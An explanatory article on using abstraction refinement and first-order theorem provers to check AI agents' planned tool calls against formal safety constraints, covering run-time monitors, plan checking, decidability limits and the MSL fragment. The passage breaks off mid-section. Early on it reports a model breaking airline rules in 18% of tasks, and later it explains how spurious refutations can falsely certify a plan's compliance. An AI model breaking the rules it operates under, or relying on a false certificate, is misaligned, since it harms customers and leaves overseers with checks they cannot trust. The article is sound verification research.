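# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for checking AI agents' planned actions against formal safety constraints

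## What does it mean to check an agent's planned actions against a formal constraint?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is an automated reasoning technique in which a program simplifies a hard logical question, answers the simplified version, and repairs the simplification whenever it has led to a wrong answer. Engineers might use it to check the behaviour of an AI agent, a program in which a language model picks actions, such as looking up a booking or issuing a refund, and other software carries them out.

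Many of these actions are hard to undo, so they should be checked beforehand. Telling the model the rules does not ensure that it follows them. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, on 50 airline customer-service tasks, with the airline's rules in its instructions and nothing to enforce them. The model broke at least one rule in 18% of the tasks. A formal constraint is such a rule written in a notation precise enough for a program to determine whether a given course of action obeys it.

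### Calls, traces and contracts

In one of those airline tasks, a customer writes "Cancel reservation RES123". The agent has a few tools, which are functions it can ask other software to run. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the values the agent passes to it. A trace records a run by listing every call in order, with its arguments and result. A well-behaved agent might produce the trace below.

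| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv (look up the booking) | RES123 | the booking record |
| 2 | No-Flown (has the customer flown none of it yet?) | RES123 | true |
| 3 | Hours-Diff (hours since booking) | booking time, current time | 12 |
| 4 | Cancel-Resv (cancel it) | RES123, "other" | cancelled |

Each tool has a contract consisting of a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy before the call, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees its output will satisfy. In an example from He and colleagues, a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation ID. *ToolGate* (2026), another system for language-model agents, uses the same pairs and calls them Hoare contracts, after Tony Hoare, the computer scientist who introduced this style of reasoning for ordinary programs.

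A contract concerns one call on its own. Most of the airline's rules concern the order of calls, and the tools do nothing to uphold them: Cancel-Resv will cancel a half-flown booking if an agent asks it to. The rule that an agent must first check for flown flights looks like this in logical notation, slightly simplified from the version that He and colleagues use:

∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

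Every call to the cancellation tool must come after a call to the flown-flights check with the same reservation ID that returned true.

The cancellation rule is a safety constraint: it allows a certain action only under a stated condition. Computer scientists define "safety" more strictly, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also gives this stricter definition: every trace that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch that already establishes the violation. The cancellation rule meets this definition because once the agent has cancelled without checking, nothing it does later can repair the trace. A rule from the file-handling tasks of He and colleagues, that an agent which writes a file must afterwards read it back, does not. The agent could still read the file at any moment before the run ends, so no opening stretch is conclusive, and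 a monitor that works by blocking bad calls cannot enforce the rule because no single call breaks it.

A plan is what the agent proposes to do before it does any of it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions with all the details filled in. This definition is too narrow for the airline example, because the agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking and doesn't know how many hours have passed until it calls a tool to find out. The plan therefore needs a branch, so He and colleagues represent a plan as a directed graph in which each edge is a tool call and a condition called a guard determines which edge the agent may follow. In their example plan, the agent looks up the booking, computes the hours since it was made, cancels if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise stops. The plan includes no check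 for flights that have already been flown, even though it looks sensible.

### One call, one plan, every run

How hard it is to catch that mistake depends on when one looks.

**Checking a call** happens at run time. When the agent proposes Cancel-Resv on RES123, a monitor holds the call until the check is complete. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general scheme. The monitor keeps a record of the current state, computes the state that the call would produce, and evaluates a yes-or-no condition on it. If the condition fails, the monitor discards the projected state and returns the reason to the agent.

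None of this requires theorem proving, because the log is a finite list of concrete values. The monitor checks "for every" by looping over the list and "there exists" by searching it. For the cancellation rule, it scans the log for an earlier No-Flown call on RES123 that returned true. If the log has *n* entries, this takes at most *n* comparisons for each cancellation. The same method works for a finished run. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a tool that turns a completed run into a finite set of facts and tests each rule against that set.

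A monitor that blocks an agent's fourth call acts too late to undo the first three, which may have left the agent with no good way to finish the task.

**Checking a plan** happens before any call. Now the booking record is unknown, and so is the number of hours. The plan has only two branches, but the hours could be any number and the record any record, so a program cannot try all the cases. It has to describe them instead. At each point in the plan, the checker of He and colleagues maintains a formula Σ that covers every combination of values the agent could have at that point. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to Σ, since that is all anyone can count on before seeing the result, and a branch adds its guard. Before each call to a tool with precondition P, under a guard g, the checker must then establish

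Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

for all values of the variables. That is a claim for a theorem prover. It is no longer a lookup.

The checker handles the cancellation rule similarly. It follows every path to its end, keeping a log of the calls the agent would make. On the cancelling path of the flawed plan, the log has one cancellation and no flown-flights check, so the plan breaks the rule whatever the tools return, and the checker rejects it before the agent touches the booking. Adding a No-Flown call would not be enough to fix the plan, because the call might return false and the rule requires true. The plan also needs a branch that avoids the cancellation when the call returns false. Someone reading a single successful trace would not notice that this branch was missing.

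He and his colleagues keep the problem manageable by rejecting any plan with a loop, which limits the length of every path. They warn that even then, the provers they rely on handle only some first-order theories and may not finish.

**Checking a policy** requires an argument that covers runs of every length. An action policy is a rule, or a trained network, that maps each state to the agent's next action. It sets no last step, so an agent that follows it might run for ten calls or ten million. A safety constraint has to hold in all of those runs, and checking them only up to some length leaves the longer ones unchecked. The usual method is induction, which means showing that the starting state is safe and that no permitted action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one.

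*Tether* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. "Policy" there means the set of rules a monitor uses to allow or block actions, rather than the agent's own way of choosing them, but the logical task is the same. The theorem is that seven safety conditions hold from every starting state and after every finite sequence of allowed actions. A language model drafts the proof, which uses induction on the sequence, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. If a condition does not hold, some finite sequence of actions breaks it, and the system looks for that sequence instead.

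### Clauses, models and refutations

Checking a plan and checking a policy both end with queries to a prover, and many provers accept queries in the same format, first-order clauses.

First-order logic describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. A term names an object and can be a constant such as *a*, a variable such as *x*, or a function applied to other terms, such as spawn(*a*). A predicate applied to terms forms an atom, such as Checked(*r*). A clause is an implication between atoms. It means that, for every value of the variables, if all the atoms to the left of the arrow are true, then at least one on the right is true. A clause with nothing on the left is a plain fact, while one with nothing on the right prohibits the atoms on the left from all being true together.

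Here is a set of two clauses about bookings:

```
→ Checked(r)
Checked(x) → MayCancel(x)
```

Suppose a clause set has two clauses. The first is that booking *r* has passed the flown-flights check, and the second is that the agent may cancel any booking *x* that has passed. A model of a clause set is a choice of which atoms are true that makes every clause true. Provers can usually treat a model as the list of true atoms that contain no variables, with everything off the list false, which is how *SPASS-AR* (Teucke and Weidenbach, 2020) defines it. The list Checked(*r*), MayCancel(*r*) is a model of the two clauses. The list Checked(*r*) alone is not, because the second clause fails when *x* is *r*. A clause set with at least one model is satisfiable.

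This set has none:

```
→ Checked(x)
Checked(r) →
```

The claim that every booking has passed the check contradicts the claim that booking *r* has not. To expose the contradiction, a prover substitutes *r* for *x* so that the two atoms match, then cancels them. This leaves the empty clause, which has nothing on either side of the arrow and which no model can make true. A derivation that ends in the empty clause is a refutation, and it shows that the clause set is unsatisfiable.

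The matching step is called unification, and the cancelling step is called resolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) credits a 1965 paper by Robinson with showing that if a clause set is unsatisfiable, a refutation by resolution exists. How long it takes to find one depends partly on the search strategy. In a toy problem from the same entry, with four starting clauses, a search that combines everything with everything reaches the empty clause on line 21, while one that always continues from its latest result reaches it on line 8.

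Refutation can also show that a conclusion follows from some assumptions. A prover adds the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions and looks for a contradiction.

Clauses cannot contain "there exists", so a Skolem function replaces it. "Every agent has a sub-agent" becomes a statement about *x* and spawn(*x*), where spawn(*x*) is a sub-agent of *x*. The translation can change a statement's exact meaning, but it preserves whether the statement is satisfiable, which is enough for a search for refutations.

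### What a program can decide

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some program stops and outputs yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Semi-decidable problems are also called recursively enumerable, because such a program can be turned into one that lists all the yes-cases. No program can reliably confirm even the yes-cases of a problem that is not recursively enumerable.

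In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure to decide whether any given first-order formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists. Turing (1936) wrote in *On Computable Numbers* that "the Hilbertian Entscheidungsproblem [decision problem] can have no solution".

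Kurt Gödel showed that every valid first-order formula has a proof, so a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one for any valid formula. First-order validity is therefore semi-decidable, though it is not decidable.

The result carries over to clause sets because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains, a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is semi-decidable, since resolution, applied exhaustively, eventually derives the empty clause from any unsatisfiable set. Satisfiability is not semi-decidable. If a program could confirm every satisfiable clause set, then alternating its steps with a search for refutations would give a decision procedure, which Church and Turing proved cannot exist.

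Two clauses are enough to show a search that never ends:

```
→ Agent(a)
Agent(x) → Agent(spawn(x))
```

The object *a* is an agent, and the sub-agent of any agent is an agent. These two statements are consistent, but plain resolution derives Agent(spawn(*a*)), then Agent(spawn(spawn(*a*))), and so on without end. A prover that suitably restricts its steps has none to take here, so it stops immediately. By Church and Turing's theorem, no set of restrictions can make resolution stop on every satisfiable input and still find every contradiction.

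Suppose the clauses describe what an agent's plan brings about and what the rules forbid, so that a contradiction means a violation. Given enough time, a prover will find every violation that follows from the clauses. But if the plan is harmless, the prover may run forever, and while it is still running, we can't tell whether the plan is harmless or has a violation that the prover hasn't found yet.

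Some restricted languages, which logicians call fragments, avoid this problem. Propositional logic, which has no variables, is decidable. So is first-order logic with only one-place predicates, such as Checked, and no functions or equality; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces that result to Leopold Löwenheim in 1915. Abstraction refinement is meant to move a question into a decidable fragment while preserving the answer.

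### Agents that read stores

A small example illustrates that move clause by clause. An operator runs several agents, each with a private data store, and any agent can spawn a sub-agent that has its own store. Reads(*x*, *y*) means that agent *x* reads agent *y*'s store. The operator gives all the agents the same plan, and because the number of agents isn't fixed, the plan is a template with a variable in it. There are two candidate templates.

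```
Own-store template:    → Reads(x, x)
Sub-agent template:    → Reads(x, spawn(x))
```

Under the own-store template, every agent reads its own store, while under the sub-agent template, it reads the store of the sub-agent it spawns. Both templates have the form of clauses that Teucke and Weidenbach use to illustrate their prover, where the predicate P and the function f have no specific meaning.

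The operator has four constraints. Each is a prohibition, so it is a clause with nothing to the right of the arrow. Testing a template against a constraint means checking whether the two clauses contradict each other.

| Constraint | As a clause | Own-store template | Sub-agent template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent a must not read b's store | Reads(a, b) → | obeys | obeys |
| Agent b must not read the store of a's sub-agent | Reads(b, spawn(a)) → | obeys | obeys |
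| Agent s, which the operator has suspended, must read nothing | Reads(s, y) → | violates | violates |
| No agent may read the store of a sub-agent it spawned | Reads(y, spawn(y)) → | obeys | violates |

The verdicts assume that different terms name different agents, so *b*, for example, is not the sub-agent of *a*. A person can check the verdicts by eye. The own-store template applies to every agent, including the suspended agent *s*, so *s* reads its own store, which the constraint forbids. In clause form, substituting *s* for both *x* and *y* makes the two atoms match and yields the empty clause.

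The own-store template never violates the ban on reading a sub-agent's store, because no agent is its own sub-agent (*y* and spawn(*y*) are always different). A person can see this quickly, but a program that tests agents one at a time, starting with *a*, spawn(*a*) and spawn(spawn(*a*)), will never finish, because it will find no violation and there will always be another agent to test.

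## How does abstraction refinement work, and which of its answers can be trusted?

Because a program cannot test infinitely many agents one at a time, it tests them in groups. Abstraction refinement is a method for choosing the groups. The program starts with a few large groups and splits one only when treating its members alike has led to a wrong answer.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), described the method for model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and looks for a run that breaks a given rule. The obstacle was the number of states. Their largest test was a computer chip, and a chip with 500 one-bit memory cells has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. Earlier researchers had used failed checks to improve a simplified system. One of them, Kurshan, described localization reduction in a 1994 book. His method kept only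 the variables closest to the rule and let the others take any value at any time. When this produced a false error, the method restored some of the missing variables in full. Clarke and colleagues could also restore part of a variable's detail, such as whether it is smaller than another variable, which kept the simplified system small.

### Twelve states in four groups

The method is a loop.

1. Sort the states into groups. Draw an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first has a step to at least one state in the second.
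2. Search this smaller graph for a path from the start to an error. If there is none, the system is correct and the program stops.
3. If there is a path, replay it on the real system. If a real run follows it, report the error and stop.
4. If no real run follows it, split a group so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

When step 2 finds no path to an error, the answer needs no further check. Every step of a real run has a matching arrow between groups, so any real run that reached an error would correspond to a path to an error in the smaller graph.

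A path in the smaller graph, however, may not correspond to any real path. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the program merges green and yellow into a group called "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" has an arrow to itself, and the merged light can stay on "go" forever, which the real light can't do. A counterexample that exists only because of the merging is called spurious.

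Another of their examples has twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, in four groups of three. If the first group is the start and the last is the error, the smaller graph has a path from start to error that goes through all four groups in order. To replay this path, the program tracks which states a real run could be in after each step.

| Group on the path | States a real run can be in |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (start) | 1, 2, 3 |
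| 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| 10, 11, 12 (error) | none |

The run gets stuck at state 9, which has no step into the last group. State 7 has such a step, but no run reaches state 7. The program put 7 and 9 in one group, which joined the way into 9 to the way out of 7 and created a path that no run can follow.

Any split that separates 7 from 9 removes the path. No arrows enter or leave state 8, so it can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues put it with 7, which makes the new groups {9} and {7, 8}. When the program searches again, it gets from the start to {4, 5, 6} and then to {9}, where it stops. The group {7, 8} still has an arrow to the error, but the search never reaches that group. This shows that the error is unreachable, using five groups instead of twelve states.

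Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm exists if there are no states like 8. Their program therefore treats every state like 8 as if it were like 7, which may create more groups than necessary.

On a finite system the loop always ends, because each split makes a group smaller and no group can have fewer than one state. A program that starts with twelve states in four groups can split at most eight times. In practice it may need far fewer rounds. The chip, a Fujitsu multimedia processor, had about 350 variables in the version Clarke and colleagues checked, and two existing model checkers failed on it. Their program simplified 144 of the variables, refined three times, and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

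An error report is only as reliable as the replay used to check it. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (Tian and Duan, 2011) proposed a quicker replay that checks each group against only its two neighbours on the path. It treats the path as spurious if some group has no state that is both reachable from the group before and able to reach the group after. This works on the twelve-state example, because state 9 is reachable but does not lead on, while state 7 leads on but is not reachable. But the test can miss other spurious paths. Suppose *a* leads to *b*₁ and *b*₁ to *c*₁, while *b*₂ leads to *c*₂ and *c*₂ to the error *d*. The groups are {*a*}, {*b*₁, *b*₂}, {*c*₁, *c*₂} and {*d*}. The second group passes because of *b*₁ and the third because of *c*₂, so the quicker replay reports a real error, even though a run from *a* ends at *c*₁ and never reaches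 *d*. The slower replay detects that the path is spurious because it carries the set of possible states forward from each step to the next.

### How interpolation finds the split

A program can list the members of each group when there are only twelve states, but when program variables range over all the integers, it needs a formula that describes where to split. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) explains how to find one. The program writes the spurious path as one long formula: *x*₁ is a starting state, a step leads from *x*₁ to a state *x*₂ in the second group, and so on up to an error state *x*₄. No run follows the path, so no values make the whole formula true. The program then cuts the formula in two at *x*₃. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second part, and mentions only what the two parts share, which here is *x*₃.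 It therefore holds for every state a real run can be in at that point, and no state that satisfies it can complete the path. In the twelve-state example, "*x*₃ = 9" is an interpolant, and sorting states by whether they equal 9 splits {7, 8, 9} in the right place. The program can extract the interpolant from the proof that the long formula is contradictory. Such a proof tends to use only the facts that matter, so the split tends to be relevant. Usually the program computes an interpolant for every position on the path. After that, no abstract path of the same length leads to an error, though a longer or shorter one still might.

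### Erring in the other direction

A program can also simplify so that every error it reports is real. In *Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement*, Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser (2007) have the program take only real steps, but turn back whenever it enters a group it has already visited. An error found this way needs no replay, because a real run has just reached it.

The drawback is that the program can miss reachable states. In an example from Păsăreanu and colleagues, the program groups states by whether *x* is less than 2. It visits a state with *x* = 1 and then skips one with *x* = 0 at the same point in the code, since both are in the same group. As a result, the search never reaches another state that the skipped one led to. A theorem prover therefore checks at each step whether the grouping has hidden a difference that matters. If it has, the program adds a finer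 test, in this case whether *x* is less than 1, and starts again. If it has not, the search was complete, and "no error" is reliable as well. Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that the method eventually reports an error if one is reachable. If none is, it may run forever.

### From groups of states to clauses

Clause sets can also be over-approximated or under-approximated. *First-Order Logic Theorem Proving and Model Building via Approximation and Instantiation* (Teucke and Weidenbach, 2015) defines a simplified clause set as an over-approximation if the original has a model whenever the simplified set has one. It is an under-approximation if the original is contradictory whenever the simplified set is.

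Inst-Gen under-approximates. It replaces the variables with particular terms and gives the resulting propositional problem to a fast solver. A contradiction can then be trusted, but a model may be wrong, and the method uses a wrong model to decide which terms to try next. The method of Teucke and Weidenbach, which they later named FO-AR (first-order approximation-refinement), over-approximates by replacing the clauses with stronger ones from a decidable fragment. With this method, a model can be trusted, but a contradiction may be wrong.

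FO-AR closely follows the loop of Clarke and colleagues, but it uses a refutation of the simplified clause set in place of a path to an error. The prover replays the refutation by trying to lift it, which means turning it step by step into a refutation of the original set. If lifting fails, the refutation is spurious, and the prover splits one of the original clauses into cases, whereas the loop of Clarke and colleagues splits a group of states.

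People who simplified problems for theorem provers ran into wrong contradictions long before FO-AR. Giunchiglia and Walsh, in *Abstract Theorem Proving*, call this the "false proof" problem and trace it to a 1981 paper by Plaisted. Their remedy was to avoid simplified versions that contradict themselves. FO-AR allows these contradictions and uses them to decide what to refine.

Two clauses are enough to show the whole loop. Teucke and Weidenbach use this pair:

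```
→ P(x, x)
P(a, b) →
```

P holds between everything and itself, and it does not hold between *a* and *b*. There is no conflict here, since *a* and *b* are different terms. The model in which P holds only between each thing and itself makes both clauses true. But the first clause uses *x* twice, and the decidable fragment that FO-AR aims for does not permit this. The prover therefore loosens the clause by giving the second position a variable of its own:

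```
→ P(x, x′)
P(a, b) →
```

P now holds for every pair, including *a* and *b*, so the set is contradictory. The refutation substitutes *a* for *x* and *b* for *x′*. To lift it, the prover must merge the two variables back into the original *x*, but *x* cannot be both *a* and *b*, so the refutation is spurious.

To refine, the prover splits the original clause into the case where *x* is *a* and the case where it is not:

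```
→ P(a, a)
→ P(x, x)     where x is not a
P(a, b) →
```

These clauses mean the same as before. When the prover loosens the second one, the condition applies to both of its variables, so neither can be *a*. The first clause pairs *a* only with itself. The clauses therefore no longer produce P(*a*, *b*), so the prover finds a model and stops.

### False alarms and false certificates

A contradiction can be good or bad news for an agent's plan, depending on how someone has turned the plan and the constraint into clauses. There are two ways to do this, and the pair of clauses above can be an example of either.

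In the first reading, P(*x*, *y*) means "agent *x* reads agent *y*'s store". The first clause is then the own-store template from the earlier example, in which every agent reads its own store, and the second clause forbids *a* to read *b*'s store. In this **violation encoding**, the clauses describe what the plan can bring about and what the constraint forbids, so a refutation means that the plan leads to something forbidden. The original pair has a model, so the plan obeys the constraint. The loosened pair, in which every agent reads every store, yields a refutation. This refutation is a false alarm, and trusting it would block a harmless plan.

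Suppose that P(*x*, *y*) means "the plan files the receipt for payment *x* in folder *y*". Under the first clause, each receipt goes in the folder with the same name as its payment. A constraint allows payment *a* only if its receipt goes into folder *b*, which the auditors read. To test whether the plan complies, we assume that it doesn't and look for a contradiction. The assumption that the receipt for *a* is not in folder *b* is again the clause "P(*a*, *b*) →". In this **compliance encoding**, the clauses give the theory of the plan and the negation of the constraint, so a refutation proves that the plan complies.

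The original pair has a model, so compliance does not follow. The theory does not imply that the receipt for *a* is where the auditors can find it. After the loosening, every receipt goes into every folder, and the prover finds a contradiction. The clauses, the loosening and the spurious refutation are the same as before, but here the refutation would falsely certify compliance, and anyone who trusted it would let the agent make a payment that the constraint does not allow.

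| Result | Violation encoding | Compliance encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the simplified set | no violation is derivable | compliance does not follow from the theory |
| Refutation that lifts | a violation is derivable | the plan complies |
| Refutation that the prover has not lifted | possibly a false alarm | possibly a false certificate |

The last row matters most when the prover runs out of time. An operator using the violation encoding can act on an unlifted refutation by blocking the plan, which at worst loses a task. Under the compliance encoding, the operator must not act on an unlifted refutation.

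The two kinds of model also differ in what they show. In the compliance encoding, a model does not prove that the plan breaks the constraint. For example, the own-store template obeys the constraint that no agent may read the store of a sub-agent it spawned, because each agent reads only its own store. But the clause → Reads(*x*, *x*) does not rule out other reads. If we add the negation of the constraint, that some agent *c* reads the store of spawn(*c*), the two clauses have a model in which *c* reads both stores. To prove compliance, the theory would need another clause that rules out all other reads.

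The violation encoding needs no such clause, because it counts only what the prover can derive. This is convenient, but if the person who wrote the clauses forgot one of the plan's effects, the prover will not derive that effect and will miss any violation that depends on it.

### When an action can turn out in more than one way

Suppose an agent sends a refund, the connection drops, and the plan is to send the refund again. The customer ends up with either one refund or two, depending on whether the first request got through. The constraint forbids paying twice. It is tempting to write this down as it stands:

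```
→ PaidTwice(r), PaidOnce(r)
PaidTwice(r) →
```

The first clause means that at least one of the two atoms is true. The set has a model in which PaidOnce(*r*) is true and PaidTwice(*r*) is false, so the prover correctly reports that the clauses are satisfiable. In a violation encoding, this looks like a cleared plan, even though the plan may pay the customer twice.

A model needs only one acceptable outcome, but a plan is safe only if every outcome is acceptable. These conditions are equivalent as long as each clause has at most one atom to the right of the arrow. The facts the prover can derive from the plan then form the smallest model of the plan's clauses, and every other model contains them. If any model respects the prohibitions, the smallest one does too, so nothing forbidden is derivable. An "or" to the right of the arrow breaks this argument because there is no longer a single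 smallest model, and a model can contain the acceptable outcome even when the plan also allows a forbidden one.

The mistake is easy to make because the "or" is a natural way to express uncertainty. Teucke and Weidenbach (2017), in *Decidability of the Monadic Shallow Linear First-Order Fragment with Straight Dismatching Constraints*, recommend clauses of this kind for representing non-determinism in security protocols.

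Refinement does not help either, and can even remove a useful warning. The 2015 version of FO-AR simplified an "or" by keeping one alternative and dropping the rest. If it keeps PaidTwice(*r*), the simplified clauses contradict the prohibition, and the prover has found the outcome the operator is worried about. But when it tries to lift the refutation, it restores the dropped alternative, finds no contradiction with PaidOnce(*r*), and ends up with a model. This result is logically correct because the clauses are satisfiable, but the clauses do not express what the operator needs to check.

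In a violation encoding, each possible outcome has to be a fact of its own:

```
→ PaidTwice(r)
→ PaidOnce(r)
PaidTwice(r) →
```

The atoms now mean only that something can happen, not that it does. The first and third clauses contradict each other, and the prover reports the violation. The atoms for both outcomes are now true together, although no single run has both outcomes, so the author must not add a clause that makes them mutually exclusive. That clause would produce a contradiction for every plan with an uncertain step.

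The change of meaning can also cause false alarms. Suppose a plan checks for flown flights, cancels the booking if the check returns true, and offers a voucher if it returns false. A constraint forbids doing both for the same booking. If both results are separate facts, the prover derives the cancellation from one and the voucher from the other, and reports a violation that no run commits. Lifting cannot expose this alarm as false, because it is a genuine refutation of the original clauses. The author has to keep the two runs apart, for instance by giving each atom a second argument that names the run:

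```
→ CheckTrue(r, u)
→ CheckFalse(r, v)
CheckTrue(x, z) → Cancelled(x, z)
CheckFalse(x, z) → Voucher(x, z)
Cancelled(x, z), Voucher(x, z) →
```

Here *u* and *v* are two possible runs. The booking is cancelled only in *u* and the customer gets a voucher only in *v*, so neither run has both, and the set has a model.

A compliance encoding should use the plain "or". The refund plan is encoded as the customer getting two refunds or one, and the negated constraint as the customer getting two. These clauses have a model, the run with two refunds, so the prover does not certify the plan. To certify a plan with an uncertain step, the prover would have to derive a contradiction from every alternative, as a proof of safety should.

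### Which answers may never arrive

Because unsatisfiability is only semi-decidable, a search in the violation encoding will eventually find any derivable violation but may never confirm that a harmless plan is harmless. In the compliance encoding, the same search will eventually find any proof of compliance that the theory permits, but it may never establish that no such proof exists.

Abstraction refinement makes an answer more likely when the clauses are satisfiable. Each round ends because it checks a simplified clause set in a decidable fragment, and the first simplified set with a model shows that the original clauses are satisfiable. But there is no limit on the number of rounds. A graph of twelve states allows only finitely many splits, whereas a clause about all agents covers infinitely many terms, so a prover can keep splitting it into ever more special cases.

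Teucke and Weidenbach proved that the simplified version of a contradictory set always has at least one refutation that lifts. The prover might still never find it, because it could keep picking spurious ones. They also proved that finitely many refinements are enough to rule out any one failed instance permanently. They point out that a prover can use this result to choose its refutations fairly, so that it eventually tries the one that lifts.

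An operator could run both encodings side by side until one raises an alarm or the other produces a certificate. This would settle many plans, but some harmless plans would raise no alarm and never receive a certificate, however much an author adds to the theory. If some correct theory proved compliance for every harmless plan, the two searches together would decide every case, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

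## How is a first-order specification turned into a decidable one?

FO-AR rewrites clauses until they all belong to the monadic shallow linear (MSL) fragment. A program can always decide whether a set of MSL clauses has a model. Teucke and Weidenbach define MSL by four restrictions.

| Restriction | In the fragment | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Monadic: every predicate has exactly one argument | → Agent(x) | → Reads(x, y) |
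| Shallow: no function inside another function on the right of the arrow | → Agent(spawn(x)) | → Agent(spawn(spawn(x))) |
| Linear: no variable twice on the right of the arrow | → Team(pair(x, y)) | → Team(pair(x, x)) |
| No equations, with one exception | b ≈ spawn(a) → | → b ≈ spawn(a) |

The linear restriction covers the whole right side at once. The clause → Writer(x), Checker(x) breaks it, although each atom contains *x* only once.

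The left side of the arrow can nest functions to any depth and repeat variables. A prohibition has nothing on the right side, so it belongs to the fragment if its predicates each have one argument. In the example of agents that read stores, the prover therefore has to loosen only the two templates and can keep the operator's four constraints unchanged.

The exception for equations allows a clause whose only atom is an equation on the left between two terms that no substitution can make equal. For example, the clause b ≈ spawn(a) → means that *b* is not the sub-agent of *a*. The verdicts on the two templates relied on such assumptions, which an author can state with these clauses. These clauses don't affect the prover's search, because nothing in the fragment can derive an equation, but they rule out models in which two names stand for the same agent.

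### From intercepted messages to agents

The fragment comes from work on security protocols, the exchanges of messages by which two computers might agree on a secret key. An intruder who overhears some messages can combine them into new ones without end, so a program cannot try every message, just as it cannot try every sub-agent. Clauses can describe all of them at once:

```
Knows(x), Knows(y) → Knows(encrypt(x, y))
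Knows(encrypt(x, y)), Knows(y) → Knows(x)
Knows(secret) →
```

Under the first two clauses, the intruder can encrypt any message it knows with any key it knows, and can decrypt a message if it knows the key. The third clause forbids it to learn the secret. This is a violation encoding, and all three clauses are in MSL.

In *Towards an Automatic Analysis of Security Protocols in First-Order Logic*, Weidenbach (1999) wrote protocols in one-place clauses like these and used the prover SPASS to find an attack on one of them, the Neuman–Stubblebine protocol. He also showed that the fragment is decidable for Horn clauses, which have at most one atom on the right. According to Teucke (2017), in *An Approximation and Refinement Approach to First-Order Automated Reasoning*, other researchers independently described an equivalent class, H1, and proved it decidable by transforming automata. In *Implementing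 H1 by Resolution*, Goubault-Larrecq built a prover for H1 and tested it on cryptographic protocols, including clauses from a tool that looks for leaked secrets in C programs.

Teucke and Weidenbach proved in 2017 that the fragment stays decidable with an "or" on the right, which had been an open problem. They needed the result for their prover, because the 2015 version kept only one alternative of each "or", and a refutation covered only the alternatives it had kept. In an example from Teucke, one clause has three alternatives and another has two, so the prover had to refute all six combinations before it could conclude that the original clauses were contradictory. Each further "or" multiplies the number of combinations. The prover can now pass these clauses to the decision procedure with their alternatives intact.

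### The three rules

The prover brings clauses into the fragment with three rules, which it applies in the order Monadic, Shallow, Linear.

The Monadic rule turns a predicate with several arguments into a function and puts one new predicate, T, in front of it:

```
P(s, t)   becomes   T(f(s, t))
```

Each predicate gets its own function, so Reads(*x*, *x*) becomes T(reads(*x*, *x*)), where T means roughly "it is true that". The translation loses no information, because each old atom corresponds to exactly one new atom and the prover can translate back at any time.

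Löwenheim's decidable logic had one-place predicates and no functions. With functions, one-place predicates can express everything that predicates with more arguments can, so MSL's decidability must come from its other restrictions. In the rest of this section, Reads(*x*, *y*) abbreviates T(reads(*x*, *y*)). The hidden function still counts toward nesting depth, so a term like spawn(*x*) inside Reads is nested too deeply.

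The Shallow rule removes such a term. Let Γ stand for the atoms on the left of a clause, and let E[*t*] be an atom on the right that contains the nested term *t*. The prover invents a new predicate S and writes two clauses in place of one:

```
Γ → E[t]   becomes   S(x′), Γ₁ → E[x′]
                     Γ₂ → S(t)
```

It can distribute the atoms of Γ between Γ₁ and Γ₂, or put an atom in both, as long as it leaves none out. (A further condition keeps the atoms about a variable together with the place where that variable occurs on the right.) For the sub-agent template, in which every agent reads the store of the sub-agent it spawned, Γ is empty and the result is

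```
→ Reads(x, spawn(x))   becomes   S(x′) → Reads(x, x′)
                                 → S(spawn(x))
```

The predicate S now holds for every sub-agent, and every agent reads the store of everything in S. The prover no longer records whose sub-agent the store belongs to, only that it belongs to some sub-agent.

The loss happens because *x* occurs in both new clauses, where it no longer has to take the same value. If the two clauses share no variable, the Shallow rule loses nothing, and the prover can sometimes arrange this. Suppose a sub-agent reads a store only if it has approval for that store:

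```
Approved(spawn(x), y) → Reads(spawn(x), y)
```

If the prover replaces spawn(x) with x′ only on the right of the arrow, it gets S(x′), Approved(spawn(x), y) → Reads(x′, y). Approval for one sub-agent would then let all of them read the store. If it makes the same replacement on the left, it gets S(x′), Approved(x′, y) → Reads(x′, y), so each approval applies only to the sub-agent it was given for.

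One could also preserve the link in the sub-agent template by giving S a second argument that records the parent:

```
S(x′, x) → Reads(x, x′)
→ S(spawn(x), x)
```

Teucke proves that this version never loses anything, but also explains why it doesn't help here. S now has two arguments, so the Monadic rule has to wrap them in a function, and spawn(*x*) is nested again. No cleverer rule can always reach a decidable fragment without changing the answer, because it would then decide every first-order question, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

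The Linear rule separates repeated variables. It gives one occurrence a new name and copies the conditions on the left for the new variable:

```
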